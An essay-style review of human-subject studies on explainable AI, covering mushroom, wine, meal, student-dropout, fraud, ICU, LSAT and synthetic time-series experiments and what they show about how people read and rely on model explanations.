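The Kraków team, from Jagiellonian University, interviewed 39 people about explanations of this model's predictions. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* reports the findings, and *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues, 2025) describes the materials in detail. Thirteen participants were experts in mycology, including commercial growers, a doctoral student and moderators of large online identification groups. Most of these experts held an official Polish certificate as mushroom identifiers. Eight other participants studied computing subjects,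 and 18 studied the social sciences and humanities. All 39 participants thought aloud while they worked through 14 slides, most of which showed charts.

Some slides gave plain statistics about the data. The others came from four well-known explanation methods:

- SHAP takes the gap between the model's average output and its output for one mushroom, and divides it among that mushroom's features. Participants saw this as a "waterfall" of steps for a single mushroom, and as a "bee swarm", a plot of how each feature pushes the prediction across many mushrooms.
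- LIME normally fits a simple model around a single case. The team averaged its results over many batches and left out the features whose average effect was close to zero, so participants saw a general chart and not the usual one for a single mushroom.
- Anchor finds a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. One slide listed conditions under which it would predict "edible" with 97.2 percent certainty.
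- DiCE produces counterfactuals. Its slide set a poisonous mushroom's original values beside altered values that would have made the model call it edible.

The experts all agreed that whether a mushroom is toxic depends on its species. They interpreted the charts using that knowledge and gave up on any chart that conflicted with it. Some skipped slides entirely and talked about fungal biology instead, because they either could not follow the chart or thought its data worthless for identification. About 77 percent offered theories of how the model had assigned specimens to species, or how it could do so better. The model had no such step, since its data contain no species names and it had learned only to separate edible from inedible mushrooms. The experts may still have been partly right, because a model trained on 247 variations of each species could do well by learning to recognise the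 species.

*User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* concludes that the experts bypassed the question of how the model worked. The interview probably encouraged this, because its main question was what each visualisation showed participants about distinguishing edible mushrooms from inedible ones. That is a question about mushrooms, and a mycologist could reasonably answer that the chart doesn't help because you have to identify the species.

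The students, by contrast, could describe what was on a chart but seldom connected it to the data behind it or to actual mushrooms. Some assumed that competent experts had helped to compile the dataset. Others suspected that ChatGPT had made up the data. They were wrong about the method but closer to the truth. A few said they would trust the AI over their own extensive knowledge of mushrooms. The team warns that these statements may be partly due to teachers interviewing students. The team had also told participants that the model was highly accurate but should only support a decision.

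The two student groups differed more in how they felt about the charts than in how they read them. The computing students rated the explanations as fairly understandable but hard work, while the other students rated them as fairly incomprehensible. Skill at reading infographics made no significant difference to how well students interpreted the explanations. The experts rated the explanations as fairly understandable in the questionnaire, but in interviews their dominant feeling was of being overwhelmed.

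Both student groups liked the Anchor slides. Nobody removed them when invited to drop unhelpful slides, and most left them at the end as a summary. This is a little worrying, since field guides warn against relying on a short list of traits that make a mushroom "edible". The 97.2 percent is also easy to mistake for the chance that the mushroom is safe, when it is the chance that the model will classify it as edible.

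After the slides, the students classified three mushrooms, two edible and one not. The experts did not do this task, so the study cannot compare how well specialists and lay people decide with the same explanations. The students' answers are weak evidence too, because calling every mushroom edible would have given two correct answers out of three, and about three of 26 students would have got all three right by tossing coins. The study had no group without explanations. The model was also almost never wrong, so the students had almost no bad advice to detect.

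The interviews were not meant as an experiment, and these are reasons not to treat them as one. They show what people may think a chart is about, and a multiple-choice test would probably have missed the mycologists' theories about species. The transcripts are public in Jagiellonian University's *XAI-FUNGI* dataset, so other researchers can check the team's interpretation.

### Six attributes and two meaningless labels

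In Singapore, *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two formats of explanation under tight control. The researchers used the same mushroom records and a second dataset that rates wines from their chemistry. They cut each dataset down to six attributes and trained a small neural network on it. The networks were right on 78.2 percent of test mushrooms and 85.0 percent of test wines. Participants had to understand how these networks behaved.

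They also labelled the AI's answers "Type 1" and "Type 2", rather than "edible" and "poisonous" or good and bad wine, to reduce bias and the influence of prior knowledge.

The explanations came from simpler models that imitate the network, either a weighted sum, which the team calls Weights, or a decision tree, which they call Rules. Both are global, meaning the same weights or tree apply to every mushroom, so a participant can learn them over time. The weighted sums tested had three or six factors, and the trees were two or three levels deep.

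An invented mushroom shows how they work. Its stem is 6 cm tall and 12 mm wide, and its flesh bruises. Under Weights, the participant multiplies each value by its factor and adds up the results:

| Attribute | Value | Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem height (cm) | 6 | +50 | +300 |
| Stem width (mm) | 12 | −30 | −360 |
| Bruises (yes = 1, no = 0) | 1 | −80 | −80 |
| Fixed adjustment | | | +40 |
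| **Total** | | | **−100** |

A positive total means Type 2 and a negative one means Type 1, so this mushroom is Type 1.

Under Rules, the participant starts at the top of the tree and answers one question at a time. Suppose the tree looks like this:

- If the stem is narrower than 10 mm, check its height. Under 5 cm means Type 1, and 5 cm or more means Type 2.
- If the stem is 10 mm wide or more, check for bruising. Bruising means Type 1, and no bruising means Type 2.

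The stem is 12 mm wide and the flesh bruises, so the answer is again Type 1, after two comparisons and no arithmetic.

Predicting the AI's answer in this way is called forward simulation. In the counterfactual version, the participant sees the AI's answer and must change one attribute, by as little as possible, so that the AI gives the other answer. With Weights, the participant works backwards from the total, which has to rise by more than 100. Each centimetre of height adds 50, so making the stem slightly taller than 8 cm is enough. Making it narrower than about 8.7 mm also works. Removing the bruising adds only 80, so the mushroom stays Type 1.

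With Rules, removing the bruising is enough to change the mushroom from Type 1 to Type 2. Making the stem narrower than 10 mm also works, because the mushroom then moves to the other branch, where its height of 6 cm makes it Type 2. If it were 4 cm tall, the narrower stem would leave it at Type 1.

The two explanations thus conflict on bruising, which can easily happen because each only approximates the same network. The participant's change counts as correct if it flips the network's answer, whatever the explanation implied.

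### What participants could predict

Before the main experiment, the team watched 24 undergraduates do these tasks while thinking aloud. Few did the full arithmetic, and some multiplied roughly and ignored small terms. Others skipped the factors and used the on-screen bars that marked each value as high or low, remembering only which attributes pushed towards which type. Those given the tree followed its branches, and without it they tried to recall the questions in order, sometimes with the wrong threshold. When participants had to flip the answer, many repeated a change they had made earlier.

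The strategies that the team recorded as the participants' own may have come partly from the tutorial. It told users of Weights that a possible shortcut was to focus on attributes with large contributions, and gave an example from the wine data.

The main experiment had 340 online participants, who saw Weights, Rules or a random mixture of the two. Each made 40 forward predictions, half of them with the explanation hidden, and saw the AI's real answer after each one. They then did 40 counterfactual tasks without feedback. (The paper reports 27,600 trials, although 340 people doing 80 each makes 27,200.) The team chose the cases so that each explanation agreed with the AI on 90 percent of them. A participant who applied the explanation perfectly would have scored 90 percent on forward simulation, and one who guessed would have scored about 50.

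For mushrooms, Rules worked better than Weights. With the explanation on the screen, participants who had the tree predicted the AI's answer 78.7 percent of the time, against 65.6 percent for those who had the weights. For wine, Weights had the advantage when the explanation was hidden, at 72.3 percent against 63.9 percent. Participants who could see the tree predicted wines correctly 74.8 percent of the time, so the advantage of Weights for wine largely reflects how well people remembered the explanation.

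Participants scored about 15 points lower on mushrooms and 11 points lower on wine when the tree was hidden, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. Rawshan and colleagues infer that rules are harder to recall than to read, and that people absorb weights more easily. This seems right for wine, but a simpler explanation for mushrooms is that participants given the weights had little accuracy to lose. They scored 65.6 percent with the weights in view, barely better than the 63.9 percent scored by others who had to recall the tree.

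Scores on the counterfactual tasks were much lower. For wine, participants flipped the AI's answer 43.6 percent of the time with Weights and 26.8 percent with Rules. For mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly. The team plausibly attributes the difficulty to having to reason backwards, but the tasks differed in other ways too. Participants chose between only two answers in the forward prediction tasks but could make many different changes in the counterfactual ones. They also always did the counterfactual tasks second, after 40 trials that gave them practice and perhaps bored them, and they never learned whether their changes had worked.

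Part of the difficulty lay in the explanations, too. A tree that agrees with the AI on 90 percent of ordinary cases may still disagree with it near the dividing line between the two types, which is where a minimal change puts the mushroom or the wine. In the team's computer simulation of its participants, moving a wine across a threshold in the tree flipped the tree's answer 61 percent of the time but the AI's only 33 percent. A real participant could have understood the tree perfectly and still failed, so the 26.8 percent partly measures how correct the explanations were, as well as how well participants understood them.

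Another 300 people, nearly half of all who started, failed a short comprehension test and did not go on to the main task. That share is far above Haag's 10 percent threshold. Some of the test questions were about the explanation formats, so the test may have excluded more people from one format than from the other. Either way, the results come only from people who understood a weighted sum or a decision tree after a page of instructions.

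### What the simplifications bought and what they cost

Cutting the mushrooms to six attributes made it possible for participants to check the explanations. A participant can follow a tree three levels deep in a few seconds and see whether its answer matches the AI's. The model in the Kraków study had 82 input features, because each possible colour or shape gets its own yes-or-no column, and participants could not check a SHAP chart against it by hand.

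The Singapore network, which used only six attributes, misclassified about one test mushroom in five, while the Kraków model, which used all 20, misclassified three in ten thousand. The two teams used different kinds of model, so the missing attributes may not account for the whole gap, but they probably account for much of it. The Singapore participants therefore learned to understand a poor classifier of mushrooms. Showing three factors or six in the explanation made no significant difference. That is reassuring for this small range, but we can infer little from it about 20 factors, let alone the thousands of pixels in a scan.

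Renaming the labels kept the Singapore participants from relying on their existing beliefs about mushrooms. Such beliefs can be strong. In the Kraków interviews, students connected their trust in the AI with the image of a toadstool, and the mycologists kept correcting the charts. If the Singapore participants had been predicting "poisonous", some would have answered from what they had heard about mushrooms, and the experiment would have measured the effects of those beliefs and of the explanation together. With "Type 1", they had to get their answers from the explanation or from feedback.

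But without their beliefs about mushrooms, participants could not notice when a reason was bad. Suppose a decision tree classifies every mushroom with a ring as edible. A forager who knows that death caps have rings would object, but would have no grounds to if the label were "Type 2". Participants could check whether the explanation described the AI correctly, but not whether the AI's reasons made sense, and a doctor using a diagnostic system would want to know both. The experiment also could not detect overreliance, because participants got the point for predicting the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong.

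The new labels also removed the stakes, which the Linz team had at least tried to simulate with a ruined stew. It seems odd to choose mushrooms partly because lay people understand them and then hide whether they are edible, the fact people care about most. The task kept only a few attribute names with realistic ranges. This makes the design similar to the recipes for aliens, with the same tight control over prior knowledge.

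The better format changed with the dataset, even though the procedure, the number of attributes, the labels and the source of participants stayed the same. Rules did better on mushrooms, and Weights did better on wine, at least when participants worked from memory. Rawshan and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the success of Rules on mushrooms. The mushroom tree was slightly smaller, with two fewer endpoints, and edibility in this dataset depends on combinations of attributes, which a tree can express but a weighted sum cannot. Wagner and colleagues had found the same when only their tree-based method classified the records perfectly. Two datasets are not enough to tell which reason matters more. Since the ranking of formats did not carry over from mushrooms to wine, there is reason to doubt that a ranking from simple tasks would hold in a hospital.

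### Simulating the participants

The Singapore team's answer is to stop looking for the best format and model how people reason with each one. Their simulated user, CoXAM, has a memory in which facts are easier to recall the more often and the more recently the user has needed them. It uses the strategies that the team saw in the interviews, and it chooses among them by weighing accuracy against time. The value of a strategy is

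V = U − γT,

where U is the probability that the strategy gives the right answer, T is the time it takes in seconds, and γ is how much the person minds each second.

For wine, with the explanation on the screen, the simulated user was right 72.1 percent of the time when it followed the tree, which took 8.7 seconds, and 75.5 percent of the time when it judged by the general direction of the weights, which took 11.2 seconds. The two strategies are equally good when γ is 0.034 / 2.5, or about 0.014. Someone willing to give up more than 1.4 percentage points of accuracy to save a second should therefore use the tree. CoXAM favoured the tree in the mixed condition for this reason.

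Rawshan and colleagues fitted three of CoXAM's settings to each participant's answers. Across 12 combinations of dataset, format and visibility, CoXAM's accuracy in forward simulation then correlated with the participants' accuracy at 0.91, with a typical error of 1.8 points. For counterfactual tasks, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error 5.5 points. These fits are good, but the team had used the same answers to set up the model. Predicting the results for a third dataset before anyone had run the experiment would be a harder test. The team also used CoXAM to infer the participants' strategies. It reports that people using Rules fell back on an earlier change in about 43 percent of counterfactual trials, but nobody asked the 340 participants what they were doing.

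The case for such a model is mostly practical. A designer could use it to find out that an explanation will probably confuse people before paying hundreds of participants to test it, to decide how many attributes to show, or to choose which strategy a tutorial should teach. The team insists that studies with real users must follow, and warns that a designer who optimises only for forward and counterfactual simulation may neglect other aims, such as appropriate trust.

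They also list limits on ecological validity. They trained CoXAM's strategy chooser beforehand on four datasets, as a substitute for a person's experience of the world. The forward tasks always came before the counterfactual tasks, which may have introduced order effects. They chose assessable explanations and low-dimensional tasks so that lay people could take part, and left specialised fields such as healthcare to future work.

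That work would need more than new data. The team recommends taking the strategies from interviews with the people who will use the system, but theirs came from undergraduates with an average age of 22. The mycologists in Kraków rejected the explanation because it left out the species, a response that none of CoXAM's strategies covers. Rawshan and colleagues describe reading an image explanation as first recognising what the highlighted region contains and then reasoning about it, and CoXAM handles only the reasoning.

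## Meals, student records and exam questions: results that change with the task

The Singapore participants earned their scores by predicting the AI's answer, but a designer usually wants to know whether an explanation would help people make the decision themselves. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used photographs of meals for both tasks, and people favoured a different explanation in each.

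### Guessing the AI's answer or judging the meal

Each of the two online experiments used 24 plates of food and a yes-or-no question about whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers chose nutrition because most people know something about it and might plausibly use an AI for it. They simulated the AI and made it wrong on six of the plates.

In the first experiment, 183 people saw a plate of food, its true fat content and an explanation, and guessed what the AI would decide, a task called forward simulation. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of them, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw its recommendation with an explanation.

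Everyone who saw explanations saw one type for 12 plates and another type for the other 12. The example-based explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI had classed as similar. The rule-based explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, such as nuts, cream cheese and cake. Participants had to supply the rule themselves, namely that nuts and cream cheese are fatty, because the list gave only the ingredients.

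| | Guessing: examples | Guessing: ingredient list | Judging: examples | Judging: ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who guessed the AI's answer trusted and preferred the examples, while people who judged the meals trusted and preferred the ingredient list. The differences in trust were small, but the team found the same pattern when it repeated both experiments. Yet when the AI was wrong, the people judging meals did worse with the ingredient list than with the examples. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which is easy to see when photographs of fries appear beside the photograph of churros.

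Buçinca and colleagues think the reversal comes from effort. People who have to guess the AI's answer must study the explanation, and they rated the ingredient list as more demanding, so they preferred the examples. People judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The team suspects that many did so when they saw a list, and perhaps took the AI for more competent because the list looked like hard work. It did not ask the people judging meals how demanding they found the explanations, so this is a conjecture. In a small follow-up that gives it some support, eleven people judged the meals in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as the guessers had. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations, although most were also graduate students rather than crowd workers.

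The result refutes the general assumption that the explanation that does best in forward simulation will also do best when people make decisions. It gives less support to the idea that proxy tasks mislead designers in practice. A designer who followed the preferences of the participants who predicted the AI's answers would have picked the examples, which turned out to be better for catching errors. One who followed the preferences of the participants who judged meals would have picked the list. Prediction scores would not have helped the designer choose, since participants predicted the AI's answer 64 percent of the time with either explanation. They would have reached about 75 percent by assuming that the AI was always right.

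The two experiments also differed in what participants knew and how much they were paid. The guessers knew the true fat content and earned $2 for about seven minutes, while the people judging meals earned $5 for about ten. The judging task was "actual" only relative to the guessing task, since nobody was going to eat the meals. Explanations raised accuracy on the judging task from 68 to 74 percent, about the same as the AI's 75 percent. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, list this among eight studies in which explanations helped people but the AI alone would have done better.

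People's opinions about explanations can be misleading in simplified versions of real jobs too. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants acting as conference organisers matched submitted papers to reviewers. Most of those who saw highlighted text thought it helped, and they felt more confident, but they made worse decisions than people without it.

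### What people check an explanation against

The meal experiments show that examples exposed errors, but they don't show how people noticed them. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 26 people think aloud while they used an AI's predictions. Half of them judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from a short profile, and the others guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant decided 16 cases alone and then again with the AI, which was wrong on six. They saw feature attributions for half of the 16 cases. For the rest, they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

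Participants used three kinds of intuition to reject the AI's answer. The first was about the outcome, as when a participant who knew that truck drivers hauling private goods earn well ignored a prediction that contradicted this. The second was about features, such as thinking the AI gave age too much weight or had overlooked the word "adjunct" in a biography. The third was about the AI's limits, and people mostly drew on it when they saw that the AI had been wrong about similar cases.

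With feature attributions, participants were right 60.6 percent of the time on the income task and 64.4 percent on the biography task, close to the 61.1 and 60.0 percent they managed alone. With examples, they were right about 71 percent of the time on both tasks. Participants given examples did better than alone when the AI was right and about the same when it was wrong. Those given attributions did worse than alone when the AI was wrong, which accounted for most of the difference between the two kinds of explanation. On biographies, people who started with the right answer kept it against wrong advice 75 percent of the time with examples and 41 percent with attributions, so examples raised self-reliance. Examples also lowered AI reliance, as people who started with the wrong answer accepted correct advice 58 percent of the time with examples and 72 percent with attributions.

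Chen and colleagues give several reasons. Highlights printed over a biography drew people's eyes to the coloured words, and one participant said that they made him or her "think less". Examples sat apart from the case, so people could form their own view first. They could also teach something. One participant learned from a similar biography that an organisation was connected with teaching, and changed her answer from psychologist to teacher. (Sampling and presentation would matter here, since an unhelpful neighbour teaches nothing.)

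The most effective signal that the AI was wrong was that it had also been wrong about similar cases. By the paper's counts, the AI was wrong in 78 of the decisions people made with examples. In 23 of these, it had also been wrong about both similar cases, and participants gave the right answer 20 times. In the other 55, they did so only 14 times. The AI was never wrong about both similar cases when its prediction for the case itself was right, so this signal raised no false alarms.

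Two similar cases with the AI's errors marked give participants a track record as well as an explanation, but not all example-based explanations include a track record. In *Are Explanations Helpful*, Wang and Yin (2021) used only examples the model had classified correctly and found that they had no advantage over feature attributions. Chen and colleagues suspect that this choice of examples explains the result.

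The three kinds of intuition also help to explain why explanations work better in familiar domains. Intuition about the outcome and about features comes from knowing the subject. Someone who knows nothing about lung disease can't form her own impression of an X-ray to compare with the AI's answer, or judge whether a highlighted patch is the right place to look. She can still notice that the AI got two similar scans wrong, if the interface shows her this. Wang and Yin tested the same explanation methods on two tasks, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend (782 participants) and predicting what kind of forest covers a piece of land (561), and the effects differed greatly. On the forest task, about which people felt they knew little, many of the methods failed to help people understand the model, recognise when it is uncertain, or trust it to the right degree.

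This gives some support to the hope that a lay participant in a familiar domain can stand in for a specialist in her own field, since both have intuitions to check explanations against. But Wang and Yin selected tasks by how much people thought they knew, and many people have firm views about criminals without being able to predict reoffending. Rong and colleagues advise researchers to choose proxy tasks that participants know something about, but not so much that it affects their judgement. That seems hard to do, because the beliefs that let a participant reject a bad explanation also sway her judgement.

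There are other reasons for caution about the figures from Chen and colleagues. Most of the 26 participants were highly educated and had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud probably made them more attentive, as it may have done with the meals. The team also deliberately included more errors than the models usually make. The models were right 62.5 percent of the time in the experiment, compared with 80.8 percent for incomes and 75.4 percent for biographies on new cases. If participants shown examples had responded to right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, but at those ordinary rates, they would have scored about 81 and 76 percent. The AI alone scores about the same, so the pair's advantage over it disappears. Participants shown attributions would still have scored lower, at about 73 percent on both tasks.

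### Six seconds for a student's future

People can check an explanation against what they know only if they read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to study trust but ended up writing about how little participants read. They showed online participants the records of Portuguese university students, with grades, credits, family background and debts, and asked who would drop out. The stated purpose was to direct extra support to students who would otherwise leave. After choosing, participants saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. Some saw no explanation, and others saw the same feature attributions presented as highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

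The team analysed 283 people, who each judged 15 students. Half of the final decisions took less than 5.9 seconds. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Among people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed this instruction.

The data did not support the researchers' first conclusion, that hardly anyone had taken the task seriously. People who decided in under two seconds were right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for those who took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people were slower on hard cases. The hidden instruction had also appeared with the easiest student in the set, when everybody had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed with them, so they had no reason to read on. Across the experiment, people took about half as long over the final decision when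 the AI agreed with them.

People can reasonably skip an explanation that would only confirm their own answer, but this makes the effect of explanations harder to measure. An experiment that averages over all cases mixes cases in which people read the explanation with many in which they only glanced at it. Spillner and colleagues suggest that when people form an opinion immediately, researchers can test an explanation's content only in cases where the AI contradicts that opinion.

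When the AI contradicted participants, they changed their answer 48 percent of the time if the AI was right and 34 percent of the time if it was wrong. Text explanations persuaded people most, sometimes to accept wrong answers. Participants without experience of AI who read text explanations changed their answer 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent of the time when it was wrong. For those with experience, the figures were 51 and 37 percent.

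### Pay, responsibility and professionals who skim

A student adviser may have to explain herself if she withholds help from a student who then drops out. Participants in the Bremen experiment never learned what became of the students, or even whether their answers were right. Researchers usually try to make up for the lack of consequences with money. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers and found bonuses in 52. In one scheme, workers gained five cents for a right prediction and lost two cents for a wrong one. Researchers often say that bonuses make an experiment more ecologically valid, but only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how pay affected the results. The few that varied the pay had mixed results. One found that rewards affected overreliance, and another found that the amount at stake made no difference to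 people's trust in the model.

Small bonuses may well make participants more careful. But they penalize all mistakes equally, whereas in decisions people have to answer for, some mistakes are usually worse than others. They also replace responsibility to another person with a few cents. So a crowd worker who is offered a bonus may not decide as a student adviser would.

Professionals have little time and may read no more than crowd workers do. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, had three professional fraud analysts review real online purchases, 500 in each condition. With the model's risk score alone, the analysts took 51 seconds per purchase. Feature attributions raised this to between 58 and 67 seconds, depending on the method, and did not reduce the money lost through wrong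 decisions. By the end, when the explanations were made of randomly chosen features, the time had fallen to 56 seconds, and the team thinks the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations.

An earlier experiment with the same analysts had found that explanations improved accuracy. There, half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15 percent in practice, and the measure counted all errors equally. Even with real users and real data, the unrealistic mix of cases may have produced the benefit, which disappeared in the more realistic test, but the team also changed several other things.

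Eye tracking of doctors has given similar results. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 19 intensive care doctors wear eye-tracking glasses while prescribing fluid and a blood-pressure drug for a mannequin. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, on average 962 times against 704 for safe advice, and almost all of the extra looks went to the recommendation. Each type of explanation got 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a sample. How much doctors looked at an explanation was unrelated to how useful they said it was. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports a similar simulation in which doctors stopped unsafe advice more often than safe advice, again without paying more attention to the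 explanations.

So skimming alone is a poor reason to dismiss online participants. They probably differ more from professionals in what they can do without reading. An intensive care doctor can recognise a dangerous dose from her knowledge of the patient's condition, a strong form of intuition about the outcome, and she can also ask somebody. Junior doctors in the simulation passed decisions up more often than senior ones, and the fraud analysts could send a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague. Participants judging meals or students had to answer yes or no, so these experiments cannot show whether an explanation helps people recognise a case they should hand over.

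### Law school questions and visual puzzles

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues studied the same kinds of support in two very different tasks. Participants were science and engineering students, paid 10 Israeli shekels (about three dollars) for each correct answer. Eighty of them answered ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with ChatGPT-5's answers on the screen. The researchers chose hard questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Each group of 20 saw one kind of support.

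| Support | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's free-text explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group that saw the AI's own explanations did better than the AI alone, which scored 60 percent. This group scored 24 points higher than the group that saw only answers, with 16 points coming from accepting right answers more often and 8 from correcting wrong ones. Explanations that merely persuaded people would produce the first gain but not the second. The groups were small, and the paper prints identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so one set is probably a mistake. The gap in accuracy is still too large to be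 due to chance. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show how much its answers helped.

The other task used RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out which of eight panels completes a grid of abstract shapes. A hundred students solved ten each. They got 24.6 percent right on their own and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent right with the AI's answer. Adding free text, heatmaps or probabilities made no significant difference. Students who read free text corrected the AI's errors least often, 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw probabilities, though this difference narrowly missed significance.

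In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 percent alone, 49.8 percent after the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the explanation has to fit the task. The reasons for an LSAT answer are in words, like the question, so a reader can check them against the passage. Readers have to turn a sentence about rotating triangles back into a picture before they can check it, and they would have the same difficulty with free text about a medical image. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that people look in an explanation for something they can test.

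But the two tasks differed in other ways that could matter as much. The puzzle explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and the researchers had asked it only for the logic behind its chosen answer. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options. Students could therefore compare the cases for different answers, which gave anyone who doubted the AI's choice a way to begin checking it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the task from those of the model and the explanations.

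Earlier results on LSAT questions also suggest that the task alone does not explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people using LSAT questions, book reviews and beer reviews. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, and did not improve accuracy more than the AI's confidence score did. The 2026 experiment reused the expert explanations from that study, and they did much less for accuracy than ChatGPT-5's text.

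## Training trials and imperfect explanations: a synthetic time series study

Cohen and colleagues could not control the quality of the explanations, so they could not tell whether free text failed on the visual puzzles because of the task or because the explanations were poor. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by making up both the data and the AI. They knew what had determined every answer, so they could show people a heatmap that was exactly right or wrong by a chosen amount. Participants had 20 practice cases to work out how the AI decided.

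### Too little practice, or too little data for the AI

A critic who complains of "limited training data" in such an experiment may be referring to the participants, who complete only a few training trials (practice cases with feedback) before the test. These trials are partly meant to get people past their initial confusion. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), an experiment with mazes, included a training phase because pilot participants had behaved unstably until they were familiar with the AI. If practice is too short, the test measures some of that confusion along with the effect of the explanation.

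The critic may instead be referring to the AI's training. A program that learns from few examples makes more mistakes on new ones, partly because it picks up patterns that appear in the sample only by chance. Suppose it has 20 labelled examples and a yes-or-no feature unrelated to the label, so that whether the two match in each example is a coin toss. The chance that they match in at least 16 examples is about 0.6 percent, and the chance that they mismatch in at least 16 is the same. Among 200 such features, we would expect about two to look like good predictors. With 2,000 examples, the chance that any of them would match at least 80 percent of the time is practically nil.

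Too little data affects the explanations as well as the answers. Baer and colleagues point out that when a model has learned a spurious pattern, an explanation can describe that pattern accurately and still be wrong about the task. A classifier that had seen only a few death caps, all photographed on one kitchen table, might have learned to recognise the table, and a correct heatmap would highlight the table. That would be very useful to a forager, because it would show that the classifier was relying on the table. None of the experiments described so far varied how much data the AI had learned from.

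### A bump hidden in a wandering line

Participants in Baer's experiment saw curves, each 200 points long. The team made each curve from a random walk, a line that moves up or down by a small random amount at each point and looks rather like a share price. They then added a bump 30 points wide at a random position. An upward bump, or peak, made the curve Class A, and a downward bump, or valley, made it Class B. The team chose the settings so that the random walk's own peaks and valleys were about the same size as the added bump, which made the added bump hard to spot unaided.

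The explanation was a heatmap laid over the curve, designed to look like the output of a feature attribution method. In the fully correct version, the highlighted strip covered the added bump, but people still had to see whether the curve under it bulged up or down. To make an explanation less correct, the team slid the strip sideways until only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped the bump. The strip moved four or five points along the curve at 85 percent, nine at 70 percent and thirteen or fourteen at 55 percent. The heatmaps were otherwise alike in colour, noise and smoothness.

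Earlier work had treated explanation correctness more crudely. Some experiments compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones. Others compared explanation methods whose outputs also look different, so a difference in people's performance could come from either appearance or correctness.

Most of that work used pictures, so the team avoided a familiar subject. In one image study they cite, participants often succeeded although the heatmaps highlighted the wrong places, which suggests that they could simply recognise what was in the picture. With meaningless curves, as with the "Type 1" and "Type 2" labels in Singapore, participants had only the explanations and the feedback to rely on. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) asked about alien physiology for the same reason. It also never mentioned AI to participants,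 and told them that the explanations came from an "alien researcher", so that their differing levels of trust in AI could not affect the results.

The team had a separate reason for inventing the AI. Nobody knows for certain what determined a trained network's output, so researchers have to estimate how correct an explanation is, and their metrics can disagree about the same heatmap. Baer and colleagues trained no model and instead used the class they had built into each curve as the AI's "answer", so the answer was never wrong.

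The study recruited 200 participants through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. All had at least a bachelor's degree and lived in Britain or the United States. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. They predicted the AI's answer in 20 training trials, seeing the answer after each prediction, and then in 20 test trials without seeing it. The median time to complete the study, including the questionnaire, was 12 minutes and 18 seconds.

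### Who worked out the rule

A participant who guessed would score .50 on average.

| Overlap of heatmap and bump | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | .237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | .179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | .131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | .125 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 percent than at 100 percent, but the comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive. The team had decided in advance that a loss of .10, or two more errors in 20, would matter. The observed loss was .066, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of .148 to a gain of .017, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a loss large enough to matter. The team had chosen the sample size assuming a standard deviation of about .17, but scores in the 100 percent group varied far more.

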